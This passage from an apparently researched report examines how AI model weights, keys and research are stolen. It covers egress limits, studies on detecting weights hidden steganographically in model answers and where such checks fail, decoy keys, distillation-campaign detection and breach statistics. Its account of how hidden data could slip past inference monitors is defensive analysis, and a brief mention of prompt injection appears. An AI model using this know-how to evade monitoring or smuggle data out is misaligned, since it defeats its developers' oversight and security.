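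Anthropic did not design these measures to stop the most capable state-backed attackers or "sophisticated insiders", which it defines as people who have or can request access to the systems that process the weights. The standard therefore did not cover the staff best placed to steal a model, although two-person approval would also hinder them. The company also uses automated alerts and decoy systems, and hires outside specialists to attack its defences. It has not published how often these specialists succeed or how quickly its staff notice them.

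The second control is a limit on egress, the traffic leaving a network. Anthropic called its version preliminary and said that introducing it had forced the company to find out how data was leaving its systems. It hopes eventually to set the limit so low that even an intruder who had taken over much of its network would struggle to get the weights out unnoticed. This is possible because the weights of a large model are so big. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits:

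- At 1 gigabit a second, copying it takes 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours.
- At 10 megabits a second, copying it takes 800,000 seconds, or about 9 days.

A thief with the faster connection could copy a terabyte overnight, while the slower one would give the security team more than a week to notice. But a limit on transfer speed only delays the theft. A thief who went unnoticed for 122 days, the median for espionage, could copy the same terabyte at less than 0.8 megabits a second. The limit therefore has to be combined with an alarm that goes off well before the transfer is complete.

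Small models can be copied quickly. The 16 gigabytes that an extortionist claimed to have taken from Novo Nordisk would take about three and a half hours to copy at 10 megabits a second, and about two minutes at a gigabit. A hospital or drug company with a small specialised model can't rely on the model's size to slow a theft, so its access logs matter more.

### Checking a model's answers for hidden data

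Servers that answer customers often have to send out hundreds of gigabytes of text a day, so a developer can't limit their traffic too severely. An intruder who controlled one could in principle hide pieces of the weights in ordinary-looking answers, a technique called steganography. There is no public case of this happening to an AI developer. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025), which has a co-author at Anthropic, presents a way to detect weights hidden like this.

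The method depends on reproducing a model's random choices. To write an answer, a model gives every possible next token a probability, and the software picks one using random numbers generated from a starting value, the seed. A second computer with the same model, prompt and seed should pick the same tokens. The developer therefore logs every prompt, answer and seed, and a separate trusted machine checks a random sample of the answers token by token. An answer with data hidden in it will contain tokens that don't match the ones the seed produces. Checking an answer is much faster than writing it because the trusted machine already has the whole text and can process every position at once.

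Even uncompromised machines sometimes produce different tokens, which complicates detection. Computers round numbers, so adding them in a different order gives slightly different results, and a second machine may pick a different token when two are nearly tied. This could happen at about 2% of tokens in the experiments. Rinberg and colleagues therefore score how plausible each token is, given ordinary rounding errors, and flag those that score too low.

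They then calculated the most data an attacker could hide without being flagged. If the check would accept k different tokens at some position, the choice among them can carry at most log₂ k bits, which is zero for one acceptable token and one bit for two. This approach doesn't require guessing how the attacker will hide the data.

Rinberg and colleagues tested the method on four freely available models, using 500 prompts and answers of up to 500 tokens. For the largest model, with 30 billion parameters, they found an attacker could use less than 0.5% of the traffic's capacity for hidden data, which would slow the theft at least 200 times. If a system sent out about a terabyte of text a day, stealing a one-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of one, and the developer may well have released a better model by then.

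The false alarm rate is less clear, because the paper's abstract gives it as below 10⁻² (1%), while its list of contributions gives 10⁻²%, a hundred times lower. If the rate applies to each token, an honest 500-token answer would contain five false alarms on average at the higher rate, while only about one such answer in twenty would contain any at the lower rate. Rinberg and colleagues let each developer decide how many flagged tokens should trigger an investigation.

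The method also assumes that the trusted machine and the logs are sound, that the attacker can't predict which answers the machine will check, and that the server has no other way to send data out. An intruder skilled enough to take over the servers that run the model might also have reached the checking system. One suggested solution is to keep the trusted machine almost entirely cut off from the network.

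*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) tested Rinberg and colleagues' method with the simplest possible rule, which raises an alarm at the first token classed as dangerous. For every model, the rule raised false alarms in at least 98% of the series of honest answers, and it always missed the simpler of the two attacks tested. Rinberg and colleagues never proposed this rule, so the result is evidence against raising an alarm over a single token, not against checking answers.

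Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues instead add up weak evidence over many answers. They first measure how often honest answers contain suspicious mismatches. They then keep a running score that starts at 1, rises after each answer with such a mismatch and falls after each answer without one. On honest traffic the score does not tend to grow, and by a theorem in probability its chance of ever reaching 200, the alarm threshold, is at most 1 in 200, or 0.5%. They allow another 0.5% for errors in measuring the honest traffic, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 1%, however long the monitoring continues.

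This method detected an attacker who didn't know the seeds in all 1,000 simulated series for each of four models, after a median of 6 to 14 answers, and it raised no false alarms. Results were mixed against an attacker who knew the seeds and sent less data. The method caught every series carrying 0.026 bits per token for Qwen3-32B, but none within 250 answers for Qwen3-30B-A3B, even at 0.030 bits. Honest copies of the second model disagree with each other about three times as often, so hidden data is harder to distinguish from rounding errors. The simulations reuse a much smaller set of real answers, so 1,000 series provide less evidence than 1,000 separate attacks would.

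At 0.03 bits per token, leaking a terabyte would take about 260 trillion tokens, or nearly three years if the system produced a terabyte of text a day at four bytes per token. A 300-bit password would take only about 10,000 tokens, so the method protects weights much better than small secrets. The guarantee on false alarms holds only while the model, software and kinds of prompts stay the same, and AI developers change all of these often.

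### Leaked keys, decoy keys and cloud logs

Secret scanning is the main way to find an exposed key before a thief uses it. A scanner searches code for strings that look like keys, which are easier to recognise when a service starts all its keys with the same few characters. It can warn a programmer before the code is published. If GitHub's scanner finds a key in public code, GitHub can notify the service that issued the key, and the service can then cancel it.

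Scanners differ in how many secrets they find and how many of their reports are correct. *A Comparative Study of Software Secrets Reporting by Secret Detection Tools* (Basak et al., 2023) tested nine of them on code in which people had already identified the real secrets. GitHub's scanner was the most precise, with 75% of its reports correct. Gitleaks, a free tool, found the largest share of the secrets, 88%, but more than half of its reports were wrong, which may lead a team to stop reading them.

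A scanner can find an exposed key, but it doesn't show whether anyone has stolen it, and it misses keys that an infostealer copies from a programmer's laptop. Finding an exposed key helps only if somebody then cancels it, and GitGuardian's figures suggest that owners often don't.

Owners can also detect theft by leaving a decoy key, which no real program uses, in a code repository or settings file. Any attempt to use it sets off an alarm, so the owner doesn't need to know what normal use looks like. False alarms come mainly from curious employees and other people's security scanners. Published tests, such as Entro's with leaked Amazon keys, have measured how quickly thieves act, but not what share of thefts a decoy reveals. An unused decoy is weak evidence that nothing was stolen, because a thief may have taken only the real keys. If someone does use the decoy, the owner should assume that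 they have also seen everything stored beside it.

Once a thief is using a real key, the evidence is in the cloud provider's logs. Four signs are especially useful:

- requests in a region the company doesn't normally use
- a newly enabled AI model or service
- a request to raise the account's usage limits
- a sudden rise in spending

Most companies rarely enable a model or raise a limit, and the log records which account did it, so a security team can ask the account's owner. If an intruder turns on AI services that the victim keeps off, as several did in Mandiant's cases, that should be obvious in the log. A new region is a weaker sign, because cloud software may choose regions automatically. No large public test has measured how many hijacked accounts these signs would reveal or how many false alarms they would cause.

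Spending is the easiest of the four to understand, but it tends to show up last. Cloud bills often lag use by several hours, so in a case as fast as Jet Night's, a billing alarm might have gone off after most of the damage was done.

Growth in legitimate AI use makes this sign harder to read. Suppose a company's AI spending rises from $10,000 a day in March to $16,000 in April, mostly because its programmers have started using coding agents. If a thief accounts for $2,000 of the increase, all of it would still look like the effect of the new tools. An alarm triggered by 10% weekly growth would go off almost every week, and the security team would soon raise the threshold or ignore it. Separate figures for each key, team and model would help, because a forgotten key that suddenly costs $2,000 a day would stand out even if the total looked normal. The standard log usually doesn't include the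 prompts, though, so an analyst may still have to ask around whether the new use is a project or a theft.

### Suspicious prompts and groups of accounts

To detect distillation, a provider first examines the prompts it receives. Anthropic's example is a prompt that tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning in full. Anyone might send such a prompt once, but it becomes suspicious when tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill. Anthropic uses classifiers, models trained to sort requests into categories, to look for such patterns and for attempts to make Claude write out its reasoning.

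Khilar (2026), in *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction*, quotes Anthropic as saying that its classifiers ban accounts "often in less than two hours" after they join a campaign, with a false positive rate below 0.1%. Both figures are good if accurate, but they come from the company that built the classifiers, and neither measures how many campaign accounts the classifiers miss.

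Limiting the number of exchanges per account doesn't work well against a campaign with thousands of accounts. In the campaigns Anthropic reported in February, 24,000 accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each. A limit of 1,000 exchanges would not have affected the average account. A limit of 100 would have cut the total from 16 million to at most 2.4 million, but a programmer using Claude for work might reach that limit in a day.

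Providers therefore need to find accounts that belong to the same campaign. Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, tested whether prompts alone are enough to do this. Khilar took real conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs, treated each network address as an account, and added made-up campaigns of 50 accounts, each no busier than an ordinary user. Methods that judged each account separately caught these campaigns in at most 1% of weeks.

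Khilar's own method looks for accounts whose topics shift in the same direction, and compares them with the most similar groups of ordinary users in earlier weeks. In 17 weeks of data not used to design it, the method caught the simplest campaigns in 86–100% of weeks, with false alarms in about 2%. It did less well against campaigns whose prompts looked more like ordinary conversation, and none of the methods caught the most natural-looking ones. A small student model trained on answers from any campaign that escaped every detector gained at most 42% as much as one trained on answers from a campaign the detectors could catch.

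These results probably overstate how well the method would work for a large provider. The campaign's accounts made up 14–50% of the accounts in each test, whereas a campaign using 50 of a provider's 100,000 accounts would make up 0.05%. When Khilar reduced the share to 2.5% or less, no method both caught the campaigns and kept false alarms low.

Ordinary users also act alike. Students ask about the same homework, and a company may test a model from several accounts. Harmless groups of accounts working through a standard set of maths questions triggered the detector in about 80% of weeks, as often as distillation did. An alarm is a good reason to have someone review the accounts, but it is too unreliable to justify banning them automatically.

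In tests on the earlier data, 94–100% of the accounts the method flagged belonged to the campaign, but it found only 12–31% of the campaign's accounts. In a study of dispatchers, the programs that decide which account sends each request, Khilar tries to find the rest from timing alone. Suppose eight copies of a program share 40 accounts, and each copy waits for an answer before it sends the next request. No more than eight accounts will be busy at once, and the number of busy accounts will stay close to eight as individual accounts start and stop. If 40 unrelated people were using the accounts, that number would vary much more.

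For several types of campaign, Khilar started with 20% of the campaign's accounts and ranked all other accounts by how closely their timing matched. Within 20 minutes of traffic, the ranking placed a campaign account above an unrelated one 92–100% of the time. Some of these tests used the records of a real AI service with up to about 3,000 accounts. The search failed on that service's traffic when it had no known accounts to start from. Some campaigns leave no timing pattern. Khilar also notes that timing shows that accounts "share machinery, not why", so a company that spreads its own work over several keys looks just like a campaign.

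Both studies are by one independent researcher, so others need to repeat them. To Khilar's credit, both papers report the predictions that turned out wrong, 74 of 184 in the first and 16 of 68 in the second.

### Why most alerts can be false

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when abuse is rare. Suppose a provider has a million accounts, of which 1,000 are abusive, and its detector catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest:

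- It correctly flags 0.95 × 1,000 = 950 accounts.
- It wrongly flags 0.01 × 999,000 = 9,990 accounts.
- The share of alerts that are right is 950 ÷ (950 + 9,990), or about 9%.

Reviewing all 10,940 flagged accounts at ten minutes each would take about 1,800 hours, roughly a year's work for one person. If the provider banned them all instead, it would lose more than ten innocent customers for every abuser.

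Reducing false alarms raises the share of alerts that are correct far more than catching the last few abusers does. If a detector caught every abusive account but wrongly flagged 1% of the others, about 9% of its alerts would be correct, as before. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the upper limit Anthropic gives, about half would be correct.

A second check can help even more. If the provider also examined the flagged accounts for shared payment cards, for example, with the same error rates as the first check, about 900 abusive accounts and 100 innocent ones would remain, and 90% of the alerts would be correct. This assumes the two checks make unrelated mistakes. In practice, the mistakes may be related, because a legitimate company's automated system might send unusual prompts at unusual times and also pay for all its accounts with one card.

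### Testing a suspect model

A provider that missed a distillation campaign may still be able to look for signs of it in the finished model. Researchers have proposed several tests that require different kinds of access. The method in *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models* (2025) requires the suspect model's weights but not the teacher's, so an outsider could use it on the many Chinese models that anyone can download. The setting in *Leave It to the Experts* (2025) requires only the ability to send questions to the suspect model and the teacher.

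*Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test for models that handle images as well as text. The investigator puts a set of questions to the suspect model and measures the probability that the teacher model assigns to each answer. A high probability means little on its own, because a good model assigns fairly high probabilities to most fluent answers. The investigator therefore repeats the test with answers from several unrelated models. If the teacher consistently assigns higher probabilities to the suspect's answers than to theirs, the suspect may have learned from the teacher.

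A simplified version of the calculation counts only the questions on which the suspect scores higher. If the models are unconnected, that should be about 50 out of 100. A count of 65 or more would count as consistent, because it would occur by chance less than once in 500 tests. The published test also accounts for the size of each difference.

Such a result is unlikely to be due to chance, but it doesn't prove that the suspect's developer collected the teacher's answers. The suspect may have picked up the teacher's style from AI-written pages on the web, as DeepSeek has suggested about R1. The result also depends on which models the suspect is compared with. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) compares the suspect with a version of the same model from before the suspected copying, which removes many irrelevant differences. Investigators can do this only if the developer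 has released that version.

Researchers also struggle to find models that haven't learned from one another, which they need to check their tests. The same paper warns that most leading models may already have done so. Its controlled experiments mainly pair models from different American companies, on the assumption that legal restrictions make copying between them less likely. Elon Musk's admission that xAI trained on OpenAI's outputs suggests that this assumption is unreliable. A test that picks the right teacher from a short list in the laboratory may also pick the most similar wrong model when the real teacher isn't on the list.

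These tests come too late to stop a campaign, but they could support a lawsuit or sanctions. The evidence would be strongest if the provider's logs and the finished model pointed to the same developer.

### Who notices first, and how late

The best figures on discovery cover intrusions of all kinds, not only those aimed at AI. Mandiant reports that 52% of victims in 2025 found the first evidence themselves, up from 43% the year before. Outsiders, such as the police or a security company, notified 34%, and the attackers notified the rest. In ransomware cases, the attackers were the first to notify 44% of victims.

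The median time to discovery rose to 14 days, from 11 in 2024. It was nine days when victims found the intrusion themselves and 25 when an outsider told them. Mandiant attributes much of the overall increase to the number of espionage and North Korean IT worker cases, both of which had a median of 122 days. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), a summary of the same data, also cites attackers' growing skill at avoiding defences. If the mix of cases explains most of the increase, defenders may not have become slower at finding a given type of intruder.

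Discovering an intrusion within two weeks may still be too late. In 2025, a criminal group that had broken into a network typically passed its access to a second group within 22 seconds, compared with more than eight hours in 2022. A team that leaves a minor alert until the next morning may by then face a different and more dangerous attacker.

The known thefts of AI assets vary more than these medians suggest.

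| Case | Who noticed first | How late |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral's "miqu" weights, 2024 | Users of a public website | Days after the upload |
| Linwei Ding's copying | Google | 19 months after the first upload |
| UNC6508's espionage | Google, which told the victims | More than a year after the first break-in |
| Poisoned LiteLLM package, March 2026 | A researcher whose computer malfunctioned | Within about 45 minutes |
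| MiniMax's distillation campaign | Anthropic | During the campaign, before MiniMax released its model |
| Campaign to extract Gemini's reasoning | Google | As it happened |

Most of the thefts of files or keys were discovered partly through luck or an outsider. For instance, Google found Ding's earlier uploads only after learning about his company. No theft of weights is publicly known to have been exposed by a limit on outbound data or a check of a model's answers, though a developer that stopped a theft this way might not announce it.

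Providers appear to detect distillation much faster than other kinds of theft, partly because the evidence is on their own servers. But they choose which campaigns to publish, and they have reason to favour the ones they caught early. The table also leaves out undetected thefts, so the typical delay is probably longer than these cases suggest, especially for espionage.

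## How often AI assets are stolen compared with other technology secrets

No public source counts thefts of AI assets and thefts of other technology secrets on the same basis. For keys, the closest is GitGuardian's scan of GitHub, which looks for every kind of secret in the same way. AI services accounted for about 4% of the new secrets it found in 2025, but these were exposed keys, and nobody knows how many of them thieves used. Model weights and research don't have even a count of exposures. Comparing their theft with that of chip designs or ordinary source code therefore requires combining figures that measure different things and estimating how much those differences could change the answer.

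### Breaches and investigations

The American telecoms company Verizon publishes one of the broadest collections of cases, the *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026). Almost a hundred contributors, including police forces, insurers and incident responders, supplied records of more than 22,000 breaches in 145 countries between October 2024 and November 2025. Verizon counts a breach only if someone has confirmed that data reached an unauthorised party. This is close to the confirmed exfiltration grade used earlier, but it also includes accidents, such as an email sent to the wrong person.

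Verizon recorded 1,099 breaches in the sector it calls Information. Money was a motive in 84% of them and espionage in 16%. *Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026), a summary by the security company Positive Technologies, puts espionage at 13% across all sectors, slightly below the Information sector's share. If the 16% applies to every breach in the sector, about 176 were motivated by espionage, but the percentage may cover only breaches whose motive investigators learned.

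The "information" category covers phone companies, broadcasters and newspapers as well as software publishers, so it isn't quite the same as "technology". An AI laboratory might instead fall under professional and scientific services, where espionage was a motive in only 5% of breaches. A chipmaker belongs to manufacturing, where the share was 15%, or about 400 of 2,713 breaches.

Attackers obtained internal data in 52% of breaches in Verizon's Information sector, personal data in 39% and credentials in 24%. None of the data types in Verizon's sector tables is specific to AI, so stolen weights would be counted under a broader category. That might be "Secrets", which means trade secrets in the public coding scheme that Verizon uses. Verizon lists only the most common data types for each sector, and Secrets isn't listed for Information, so its share there is presumably no higher than 24%.

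A better guess comes from the nine other sectors for which Verizon gives both the share of breaches involving espionage and the share exposing Secrets. The two shares are within three percentage points of each other in every sector except agriculture. For example, they are 33% and 30% in public administration, 20% and 20% in entertainment, and 71% and 68% in utilities. If the Information sector follows the same pattern, about one in six of its breaches exposed trade secrets. The shares may match because spies usually take secrets, or only because the people who code the cases assume they do.

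Verizon also tracks company data that employees send to AI tools without permission. Source code was the most common type, and 3.2% of these violations involved research or technical documents. These employees may be giving away valuable secrets, but they aren't stealing from an AI service. A headline about "AI and intellectual property loss" could refer to either this kind of disclosure or theft from an AI service.

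Mandiant's figures come from a smaller set of cases that its own staff investigated. According to Google Cloud, Mandiant found evidence of data theft in 40% of its 2025 investigations, up from 37% in 2024. In 16% of all investigations, the theft was part of an extortion attempt, with or without ransomware. In another 24%, the attackers, some of whom were spies, took data and, as far as Mandiant could tell, demanded nothing for it.

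The 40% figure counts intellectual property, customer records and passwords together. In many cases the attackers wanted credentials and network information to help them get further in. In several others they copied code repositories and then searched them for keys. Attackers therefore sometimes steal source code without wanting the code itself, and an AI company may have lost its training methods to someone who was looking for a cloud password.

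High-tech companies accounted for 17% of Mandiant's investigations, more than any other sector, with finance second at 14.6%. IBM's *X-Force Threat Intelligence Index 2026* (2026) ranks manufacturing first, with 27.7% of incidents, and finance second, with 27%. The two firms have different clients and classify them differently. Mandiant's list has no manufacturing category, so a chipmaker that IBM would count as a manufacturer may well be a high-tech company in Mandiant's figures. Neither ranking is good evidence that attackers prefer technology secrets.

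### What counts as an "AI breach"

For IBM's yearly survey of what breaches cost, the 2026 edition, the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, studied 602 organisations breached between March 2025 and February 2026. More than 20% of them reported a breach targeting AI models or applications, according to IBM's *One in Four Malicious Breaches are AI-Enabled* (2026). The law firm Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) gives the exact share as 21%. In the same survey, attackers took intellectual property in 32% of breaches, according to Security Management's *Threat Actors Embrace AI* (2026).

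The 32% figure covers breaches in which attackers took intellectual property, while the 21% figure covers breaches in which they attacked AI assets, whether or not they took anything. The ratio of the two therefore doesn't show how often AI assets are stolen compared with all intellectual property.

IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) defines an AI-related breach as any attack on AI models or applications. That includes prompt injection, in which an attacker feeds a model text that makes it ignore its instructions. If someone tricked a shop's chatbot into revealing another customer's address, the shop could report an AI breach even though no one had stolen its model. The definition also includes model inversion, in which an attacker reconstructs training data from a model's answers. This is closer to stealing an AI asset, since the attacker obtains part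 of a dataset. Baker Donelson describes the category as covering AI systems, training data or infrastructure, so a break-in at a cloud server that happened to run a model might also qualify.

The most common causes of the AI breaches were compromised APIs, applications or plug-ins (27%) and badly configured cloud systems (also 27%). These weaknesses could let someone copy a model, but IBM didn't say in its announcement how often that happened.

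IBM's sample makes the figure harder to apply to theft. It included only organisations that had already had a breach, so 21% isn't the chance that a company using AI will be attacked. If one company in ten had a breach each year (an invented figure), about 2% would have an AI breach. Each breach in the study also involved between 2,590 and 115,380 compromised records. A stolen model contains no customer records in the usual sense, so a company that lost only its model weights probably wouldn't have been included.

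The previous year's figure of 13% comes from IBM's *13% Of Organizations Reported Breaches Of AI Models Or Applications* (2025), the first edition to examine AI security. In samples of about 600 organisations, the rise from 13% to 21% is an increase from about 80 organisations to about 125. That would be too large to be chance if the samples were random, but they weren't. Companies were also using far more AI by the second year. Shadow AI, meaning AI tools that employees use without their company's approval, figured in breaches at 20% of organisations in IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025) and at 43% a year later. As companies use more AI, attackers who aren't specifically looking for it will come across it more often.

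The share of breaches involving intellectual property barely changed over the same period, from 33% in the 2025 edition, according to ASIS International's *Global Data Breach Costs Drop*, to 32% in 2026. A company would presumably count a stolen proprietary model as intellectual property, so if model theft had driven the rise in AI breaches, this share might have risen too. This is weak evidence, because losses of other intellectual property could have fallen, but it fits the view that most AI breaches are attacks on applications.

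IBM sells the security products that its survey recommends, so it benefits commercially from a broad definition. The 21% may still be accurate for attacks on AI systems, but it doesn't measure how often models are stolen.

### Lawsuits, prosecutions and known espionage

Court records cover a different part of the problem, mostly thefts by people the victim knew. Lex Machina, a litigation analytics company, counted about 1,200 trade-secret suits in US federal courts in 2024. That total includes every kind of business secret, and a suit over a customer list counts the same as one over a chip design. It excludes suits in state courts. The AI cases described earlier, such as xAI's suits, are a tiny part of the total, but nobody has published a systematic count of AI suits to compare with it.

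Prosecutions are much rarer. *Racial Disparities in Economic Espionage Act Prosecutions* (2021), by the legal scholar Andrew Chongseh Kim, identified 190 cases against 276 people between 1996 and 2020 under the Act, which was later used to charge Linwei Ding. That is fewer than eight cases a year, including both economic espionage and ordinary theft of trade secrets. Ding's case alone isn't enough to estimate a rate for AI.

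The best-known list of spying cases is the *Survey of Chinese Espionage in the United States Since 2000*, compiled by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. It was last updated in 2023 and contains 224 publicly reported instances. The spies wanted commercial technology in 54% of them and military technology in 29%, and 46% involved hacking. The survey leaves out attempts to smuggle restricted goods and more than 1,200 intellectual property lawsuits that American companies brought against Chinese parties.

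The CSIS list averages about ten cases a year, but in January 2022 the FBI's director said the bureau had more than 2,000 open investigations into Chinese government attempts to steal information or technology. Some of those will have come to nothing, but the public list clearly covers only a small share of what the bureau was investigating. CSIS last updated the list before prosecutors charged Ding, so it can't be used to tell whether AI has become a more common target since.

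| Source | Unit counted | Population | Period | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verizon | Breaches with an espionage motive | 1,099 breaches in the Information sector | October 2024 to November 2025 | 16% |
| Verizon | Breaches that exposed internal data | The same | The same | 52% |
| Verizon | Breaches that exposed credentials | The same | The same | 24% |
| Google Cloud | Investigations with evidence of data theft | Mandiant's investigations | 2025 | 40% |
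| Google Cloud | Investigations at high-tech companies | The same | 2025 | 17% |
| Security Management, on IBM's survey | Breaches in which attackers took intellectual property | 602 organisations that had a breach | March 2025 to February 2026 | 32% |
| Baker Donelson, on IBM's survey | Breaches involving AI models, applications or infrastructure | The same | The same | 21% |
| Lex Machina | Trade-secret suits | US federal courts | 2024 | About 1,200 |
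| Kim | Prosecutions under the Economic Espionage Act | United States | 1996 to 2020 | 190 cases |
| CSIS | Publicly reported Chinese espionage | Targets in the United States | 2000 to early 2023 | 224 instances |

Adding these figures together would count some cases more than once, since the same hacking case can be recorded as a breach, a prosecution and an entry on the CSIS list. Verizon and Mandiant both report 16% for espionage, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. Verizon's is a share of breaches in its Information category, while Mandiant's is a share of the groups it observed, and one group may break into one company or many.

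### Stolen source code and chip designs

Individual thefts are a better comparison for an AI theft than the totals are. Over about a month in February and March 2022, the extortion group Lapsus$, which included teenagers, stole source code from Nvidia, Samsung and Microsoft. The group got in by buying passwords, bribing employees and sending people repeated login requests until someone approved one. RAND's experts later scored several of these methods highly as ways to get at model weights.

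Lapsus$ claimed to have a terabyte of Nvidia's data. Nvidia confirmed that the attackers had taken employees' credentials and some proprietary information. Besides money, the group demanded that Nvidia remove a limit on cryptocurrency mining from its graphics cards. The files it published included source code for DLSS, which uses a neural network to sharpen the picture in video games. Although DLSS is AI technology, the theft was recorded as a loss of source code, two years before most analysts began to treat AI assets as a separate category.

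The group stole and published about 190 gigabytes of Samsung's data, including code for its Galaxy phones. GitGuardian searched the files and found more than 6,600 keys and passwords, so a thief looking for either code or credentials would have got both.

Microsoft said that Lapsus$ had used a single compromised account. The group published about 37 gigabytes, which it said included code for the Bing search engine and the Cortana assistant. Microsoft replied that it doesn't rely on the secrecy of its code for security. A stolen copy of Bing's code is of limited use without Bing's servers and data, but a leading model's weights are most of what a thief needs to run it. One theft of weights may therefore do more damage than many thefts of code, which comparing the number of thefts doesn't measure.

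All three thefts became public quickly because Lapsus$ boasted about them on Telegram. Cases in the chip industry are usually less public, and they more closely resemble the theft of AI research.

In 2025 the Taiwanese company TSMC, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, noticed unusual access to files on its newest manufacturing process and reported it. Prosecutors charged three engineers that August. They alleged that one of them, who had left TSMC for the equipment maker Tokyo Electron, got former colleagues to let him photograph confidential documents. Prosecutors said he wanted to help Tokyo Electron's machines qualify for TSMC's production lines. In December prosecutors also charged Tokyo Electron's Taiwanese subsidiary. The company said it had dismissed the employee and found no sign that it had told him to obtain the information.

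ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines needed for the most advanced chips, disclosed in February 2023 that a former employee in China had taken data about its technology. The company said the theft wasn't material to its business but might have broken export rules. In July 2025 a court in Rotterdam sentenced another former ASML employee, a Russian engineer, to three years in prison for passing information on chip manufacturing to someone in Russia. He was sentenced for breaking sanctions law, so a search limited to trade-secret convictions would miss his case.

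Hackers have also targeted chip designs. The Dutch newspaper *NRC* reported in 2023 that a group linked to China had been inside the network of the chipmaker NXP from late 2017 until early 2020. NXP said it had suffered no material damage. Investigators found the group only after following a trail from a break-in at a Dutch airline. The group went undetected for more than two years, longer than UNC6508 did in its search for AI research, even though chip companies have had decades to learn what spies want from them.

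### Why a raw count misleads

Very few organisations hold model weights that a rival or a government would want, whereas almost every company that writes software has source code. Thieves can therefore steal weights less often than code even when each holder of weights faces a higher risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that in one year thieves take valuable weights from one of 50 holders and source code from 200 of 100,000 companies. Code thefts outnumber weight thefts by 200 to one, but the risk is 2% for each holder of weights and 0.2% for each holder of code, a tenfold difference.

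The result depends on who counts as a holder. If the first group includes every hospital and bank that has adapted a small model, there might be 20,000 holders instead of 50, and the rate would fall to 0.005% unless there were more thefts among them. Nobody has counted these organisations. Many of the models they use are also free to download, so copies of those models aren't worth stealing.

Cases are also misclassified. The theft of DLSS was recorded as "source code". The emails that UNC6508 forwarded would probably count as "internal data" in Verizon's scheme, even if they contained AI research. The Beijing court that compared two companies' cartoon filters decided the case under unfair competition law. Most such errors hide AI thefts among other thefts, because until recently few people had a reason to label a theft as AI theft. That may be changing, since extortionists and companies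 that sell protection for AI both have an interest in using the label.

Differences in detection rates can distort the comparison even more. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that investigators know of 5 thefts of AI assets and 100 thefts of other technology secrets, having detected 20% of the AI thefts and 60% of the others.

- The ratio among known thefts is 5 ÷ 100 = 0.05.
- The true number of AI thefts is 5 ÷ 0.20 = 25.
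- The true number of other thefts is 100 ÷ 0.60 = 167.
- The true ratio is 25 ÷ 167 = 0.15.

If investigators detect 20% of AI thefts and 60% of other technology thefts, the true ratio of AI thefts to other thefts is three times the ratio among known cases, or about 0.15. Only the ratio between the detection rates matters, so rates of 2% and 6% would give the same result. If investigators instead detect 60% of AI thefts and 20% of the others, the same 105 known cases imply a true ratio of about 0.017, one-ninth as high.

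Misfiling makes the problem worse. If 4 of the 100 other thefts were really thefts of AI assets, the known cases would be 9 AI thefts and 96 others. At the original detection rates, the true numbers would be 45 and 160, a ratio of 0.28. The initial estimate of 0.05 would then be too low by a factor of more than five, even though only 4 of the 105 known cases were mislabelled.

Detection rates are unknown, but they probably bias the comparison differently for each type of asset. The owner of a misused AI key gets a bill, whereas a stolen password to a file store may produce no charge. Known cases may therefore overstate how common AI key theft is compared with the theft of other credentials. For research know-how, there is little reason to expect detection rates to differ between AI and chip-making, because an engineer can photograph a screen in either industry.

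The weights of a leading model should be harder to steal unnoticed than a folder of chip designs because the files are larger, but a small model's weights could be copied to a memory stick. Security Management reports that someone copied data to removable media in nearly 10% of the breaches in IBM's survey. Those breaches took the longest to contain, an average of 258 days compared with 247 for all breaches, because neither malware scans nor checks on incoming traffic detect them.

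Counts of publicly known thefts also need correcting for thefts that victims detect but don't disclose. If companies detect half of all thefts and disclose a fifth of those, the public learns of one in ten. Companies often have a legal duty to disclose the theft of customers' personal data, but many have no such duty when a model or chip design is stolen. Nondisclosure affects AI models and chip designs about equally, so it distorts a comparison between them less than a comparison of either with customer data.

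### How far the figures go for each asset

Model weights make up a small share of the known thefts of technology secrets. Lapsus$ stole source code from three large companies in about a month, while three leaks of unreleased weights are publicly known from 2022 to 2024. The extortion cases of 2026 add a few smaller models to the total.

Each developer's risk of having a leading model's weights stolen may be close to zero, but the public record is too limited to establish that. By mid-2025 about a dozen developers had trained a model with at least as much computing power as GPT-4 is thought to have needed, according to the research group Epoch AI. Counting 12 developers over three years gives 36 developer-years without a publicly confirmed break-in that took a leading model's weights. When an event hasn't happened in n independent trials, a standard rule of thumb puts the upper limit on its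 rate at about 3 ÷ n, with 95% confidence. That gives 3 ÷ 36, or about 8% a year for each developer. If only one such theft in five became public, the limit would be about 40%.

It is reasonable to say that thieves take AI research and code in the same ways as other technology secrets, and that known AI cases are few compared with the roughly 1,200 trade-secret suits a year. Whether they are also few relative to the number of AI companies is unknown. Many AI cases could also be going uncounted, because Verizon's sector tables do not show them separately. If a tenth of the roughly 176 espionage breaches in the Information sector had involved AI research, that would be about 18 cases, more than all the publicly known ones.

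Thieves take AI keys more often than any other AI asset, and the evidence for this is much better than the evidence for any claim about weights or research. Even a small fraction of the stolen secrets on the "Recon" server would outnumber all known thefts of weights. But AI keys are probably still a minority of all stolen passwords and keys, as they are of the secrets exposed on GitHub. Thieves often take AI keys along with everything else on the machine, as the LiteLLM malware did, so many thefts of AI keys are also thefts of cloud passwords and belong in both counts.
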